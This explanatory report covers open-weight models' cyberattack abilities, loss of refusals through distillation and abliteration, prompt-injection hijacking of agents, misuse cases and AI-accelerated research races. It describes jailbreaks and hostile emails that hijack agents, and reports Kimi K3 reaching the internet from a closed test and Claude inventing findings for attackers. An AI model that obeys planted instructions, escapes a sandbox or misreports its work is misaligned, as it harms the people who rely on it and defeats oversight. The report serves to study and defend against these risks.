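The UK's AI Security Institute then tested the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated company networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been among the leading closed models in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results. The institute had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot sells it.

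| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, agent starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, agent starts outside | 1 of 10 | None |
| Network with no known weaknesses | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, "comparable" is a loose description, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks had no staff watching for intruders, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms, so companies with working security teams would be harder targets, though many small companies have no such team. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, breaking into the first network would cost about $140 on average.

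Moonshot stayed behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they completed. But the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro might also have failed there, and the institute did not test whether the model could build new exploits, a task where missing data may matter more. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on security material to try to restore what Moonshot removed.

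### How safeguards get lost

US developers protect their closed models by training them to refuse certain requests and by running separate checks on their own servers, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and systems that look for suspicious accounts.

A company that copies a model by training on its outputs can unintentionally lose the original's refusals. Copiers usually keep only the trajectories that completed a task, which removes refusals along with failed attempts. The student model is therefore trained on thousands of examples of an agent doing what someone asked and almost none of an agent declining. In February, Anthropic warned that illegally copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it published no measurements to support this.

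GLM-5.2 is a partial counterexample. The US government accuses its developer, Z.AI, of copying American models, yet GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests that CAISI gave it. A developer can evidently add refusals with its own training, but that training costs money and does not raise its models' scores on coding tests.

Refusals may also limit what a copier can learn about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

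The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible if the safeguards on Claude and GPT blocked most requests to build exploits, because the copied data would then contain few examples. If so, further training overcame the limitation within about three months, raising the unfiltered K3.1 Pro to 90.5% on Moonshot's test.

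Checks that run on a server are not part of a model's weights, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. A company that hosts an open-weight model can install its own classifiers, but a criminal has no reason to. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals, either through further training or by altering the parts of the model that produce them, a method called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse them.

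### How the models compare

In its first large comparison, published in September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals) and planted malicious instructions in material that agents read as part of their work. The later evaluations below used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Model | Harmful requests | Hijacking by planted instructions |
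|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025) | Complied with 94% under the jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow them |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks | Resisted every publicly known attack |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Attempted to build exploits and attack networks | No figure |
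| Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026) | Refused nothing in the simulated network attacks | No figure |

The US government has a stake in these results. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The later reports are more even-handed, and CAISI says GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models. Britain's institute has also found that Kimi models assist with attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading models in ability but much further behind in safety.

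In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added checks, while the US models had all the protections that apply to ordinary customers. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between downloading a model and subscribing to one, but it is not a fair comparison of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. CAISI notes that Z.AI's own service might give different results.

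GLM-5.2 refused requests that stated a criminal purpose but built exploits when the request didn't state one. Honest security staff also build exploits, to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work couldn't help them do this. The developer of a closed model can decide what to allow partly by who is asking, because it has a record of the customer's account and past requests. A downloaded model has only the text it is given, and an attacker can leave the criminal purpose out of that text.

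### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. This works because that material enters the same prompt as the user's request. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Suppose a shop's agent is matching refund requests to orders, and one customer's email contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the email's author has hijacked it without breaking into the shop's computers.

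An attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares two invented agents, one of which is 12 times as easy to hijack in a single attempt.

| Attempts | p = 0.5% | p = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 25 | 12% | 79% |
| 100 | 39% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% |

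After 500 attempts, both agents have probably been hijacked at least once, so the safer agent's twelvefold advantage has nearly disappeared. The safer agent still gives a company more time to notice the attack. An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of hijacking it, compared with 12 for the weaker agent, and a company is much more likely to notice 139 suspicious emails than 12.

Real attempts are not independent. In January 2025, CAISI reported tests of five malicious tasks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since replaced. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 80%. An average of 57% can combine tasks that nearly always work with others that almost never do, and repeating the latter rarely helps. If four of the five tasks always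 succeeded eventually and the fifth never did, the result would be exactly 80%. A company therefore needs to know the success rate for the actions that would hurt it most, as well as the average.

A good score against known attacks can be misleading. In the same tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the best of the new attacks that CAISI and its British counterpart designed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks may be misleading for the same reason. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. That search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

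No developer has solved the problem of agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. The most capable models were not always the safest.

Attacks that beat the more robust models were also likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This limits one danger of open weights, which is that attackers can practise on a downloaded model as often as they like with nobody watching. Attacks developed this way may fail against a more robust closed model. The risk is greatest for companies that use the same open model.

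Copying probably doesn't transfer much resistance to injection either. A student model trained on ordinary coding jobs encounters few planted instructions, so it has little chance to learn to ignore them. A developer can build environments with hostile emails and web pages and reward the agent for finishing the user's task anyway, but this is extra work.

Users can also limit the damage. An agent that may read the shop's mail but must ask before sending anything cannot give away the customer list on its own, even if it is hijacked. The harness enforces this rule, so a company can add it to an open-weight model as easily as to a closed one. But people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

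### Misuse so far

The best-known case involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few of the decisions. It also said Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, which slowed the attackers. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claims.

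The attackers had presented the work as legitimate security testing, so Claude's refusals failed for much the same reason as GLM-5.2's. But because Claude ran on a hosted service, Anthropic could detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer could have done any of this.

In February 2026, Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on from better-protected targets. AI had apparently let the attacker work at the scale of a team, but without an expert's skill.

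Some evidence suggests that attackers also choose models for their weak safeguards. According to the news site Forkast, the security company Unit 42 documented attackers who picked DeepSeek for this reason. It is hard to know how common this is, because developers of closed models find misuse by examining their own traffic, while misuse of a downloaded model comes to light only if the attacker leaves traces elsewhere. The known cases therefore almost certainly understate the share of misuse that involves open-weight models.

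### Restricting who gets the model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by limiting who can use a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Although its safety policy did not require it to restrict access, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

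Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting security flaws, but showed no clear practical gain in finding them.

CAISI's results are compatible with that view. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which gives the model the flaw, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on hacking puzzles that also require the model to find the flaw. Puzzles are a poor substitute for large real programs, so this doesn't settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

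The full restriction lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in November. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at attacking networks as Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable ability within seven months of Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

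Seven months still helps if defenders use the time to repair software. But the benefit goes mainly to the chosen partners and the people who use their products. A hospital with an old scheduling system that no partner maintains is no safer than before, and it will face better-equipped attackers when the seven months end.

### What defenders gain

Moonshot argues that open weights help with this problem by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Organisations can also run legitimate tests that a closed provider's classifier might block. However, hospitals and small companies may not have staff who can do this work.

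AI systems can both find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Those systems used models that are now more than a year old. More recently, Microsoft's AI found 225 hidden flaws in Windows, most of them rated critical or high, according to a headline in Paktechstan.

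Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and the official fix, which is roughly what an attacker has on the day a company publishes an update. By July, the best models could use about half of those flaws to take full control of the target. Users who take weeks to install updates are therefore more exposed than before, even when defenders found the flaw first.

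Open weights also make it easier for outsiders to examine a model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own machines. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited Kimi K3 with different amounts of filtering, published its logs and invited Moonshot to reply. The results of outside tests can be hard to interpret. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the start-up Frontier Security caught K3 using the public internet during a closed test, which led to a dispute over whether the model or the test's set-up was at fault. Outside testers can publish the problems they find, but they can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

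The faster open models catch up with the frontier, the less time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models are much cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

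The British institute expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027, and repeats official advice to invest in basic protections. Those protections still help a lot against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which never broke into the network with no known weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra did, so a company that only fixes known flaws may be vulnerable once an open model can do the same.

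## How the contest over agents affects the pace of AI development

AI developers use their coding agents to help build the next model, and a stronger model makes a better agent for the next round of research. This loop has limits. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that agents speed up research but do not by themselves bring a developer more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. The pace of AI development therefore depends on how much research agents can do and how much progress that research produces.

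### Time horizons

The most quoted measure of agents' progress comes from the evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks for reward hacking and fits a curve, which can be written as

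p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, an agent would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The time an agent spends working on a task is usually several times shorter than its horizon. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of solving each task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

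The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. They also report that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

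The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's horizons are well above the 2-to-30-minute range, so this finding matters more for interpreting past growth than the current pace.

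Progress is also slower where nobody can write a grader. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much. Choosing what to research next is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug, so models may improve at it more slowly.

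### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says people still choose the company's research priorities.

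OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives agents' success rates on actual tasks that its researchers delegated to them. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds the figures for longer tasks.

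| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But these 80% estimates are close to those implied by a comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An extrapolation of METR's results predicts nearly 27 hours.

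Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tasks much tidier than real work. Some of the gap may have other causes. Researchers sometimes delegate impossible tasks, and OpenAI's tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Still, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. This suggests that agents are becoming capable of longer tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable. They may still be reliable enough for research, since a lab can discard failed experiments if it can recognise them.

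OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra.

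### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic, whose business plan depends on the loop, declared on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must plausibly be the cause. The company based its declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

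Anthropic gave METR data on training, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they improved 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure in its forecasts.

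The 80% figure is the weakest part of this. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the figure. Anthropic's own index, which weights tasks by human working time, is also less direct evidence. On that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude.

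METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some reason to trust METR's independence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

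### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For the total to double, methods must improve at a rate x that satisfies

0.5 + 0.5x = 2

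so x = 3. If methods supplied two-thirds of the old progress, x is 2.5.

Finding better methods also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace of AI development takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about twelve times.

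OpenAI's survey suggests a much smaller uplift. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, an uplift of about 1.7 times. Both figures are opinions, and the questions differ, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on either.

The square-root relationship is also why some people think computing power, not agents, sets the pace. With the same chips, a hundredfold increase in labour brings only a tenfold increase in the rate of improvement. Even that is too optimistic if some experiments have to be large, because clever agents would still have to wait for chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent gains,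 but he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, made their predicted dates much earlier after METR's report. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. They take the 1.7 figure as given, so its uncertainty carries over to their forecasts.

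### A leader with a close follower

Developers behind the leaders can also use their AI models to help build better ones. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped train itself. These developers can also pay to use a leader's agent, as US agencies say MiniMax did with Claude Code. When a leader sells a better coding agent, its rivals can therefore use it for their own research.

Close followers already affect what leading developers reveal. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information that could accelerate other developers. Close followers may also affect how much care a leader takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.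 The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win only by taking slightly less than s − Δ, and that victory is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

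s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e.

| Situation | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant follower | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Copying halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Half the lead and half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
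| Half the lead, bitter enemies | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The argument for worrying about the spread of capabilities is that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious, and copying, open weights and shared suppliers shorten that lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. AI developers know a great deal about each other's capabilities because they publish benchmark scores and can test each other's models on the day of release.

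Unlike the race in the model, the market for agents has no finishing line. Developers release new models every few months, and a company that ships a reckless agent can lose its customers within months. The race model also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, but a follower can do harm by publishing weights without safeguards. Finally, it treats capabilities as fixed at the start, although a follower can learn from the outputs of the models the leader sells. A leader that keeps its best model to itself may therefore lengthen its lead, which preserves its time for caution but leaves everyone else knowing less about what it has built.

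Because agents can speed up the development of better agents, their spread among developers can also keep one company from pulling too far ahead. Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind stays at the old one. A year later, the gap is 16 months of progress at the old pace. If agents keep raising the leader's speed, one company could end up far ahead of every competitor and government. A follower with equally good agents prevents this. People who fear a careless race and people who fear a single dominant company can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether Moonshot should publish its weights.

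### Proposals to slow down together

If a developer would lose its lead by being cautious, the obvious remedy is for all developers to be cautious at once. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would have to exist before any agreement to slow down could work. METR's assessment shows how hard this will be, since even an evaluator with unusual access could not publish most of its evidence.

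Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Of the current proposals, his interferes most directly with the use of AI to build better AI, because a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

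Research would continue during the wait, but with older agents. If the new model would have doubled the pace, a 75-day wait would lose 75 days of progress at the old pace, which the developer could make up in about 38 days once the wait ended. This is a modest delay for each generation, and the wait gives evaluators time to find problems before the model influences its successor. However, the wait is about as long as the lead it would put at risk, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Leading developers could meet such requirements more easily than a start-up could. Amodei opposes a general pause, while Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause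 followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make automated researchers safe.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes a series of agreed limits, each of which a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

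perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ))

where p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Kaplan objects that this misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious for agents, which owe much of their skill in coding and computer use to training that comes after text prediction. A developer could stay within the limit while its agents became much better at research.

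Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump in September. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps could expose careless automation of research, but they don't limit how fast companies can automate it.

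No Chinese developer is among the six, and a US law could not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek at home. In the race model, however, a rule that binds only the leader can still make a disaster less likely. If copying has halved the lead and the law holds the leader to precautions of 0.8, the follower wins by taking just under 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 40%, because the follower can take more precautions and still get ahead. The leader would resist such a law because it loses the race. The gain in safety depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the model assumes. A follower that thinks the danger is exaggerated would take precautions below 0.6, and if they fell below 0.4, the rule would make a disaster more likely than no rule at all.
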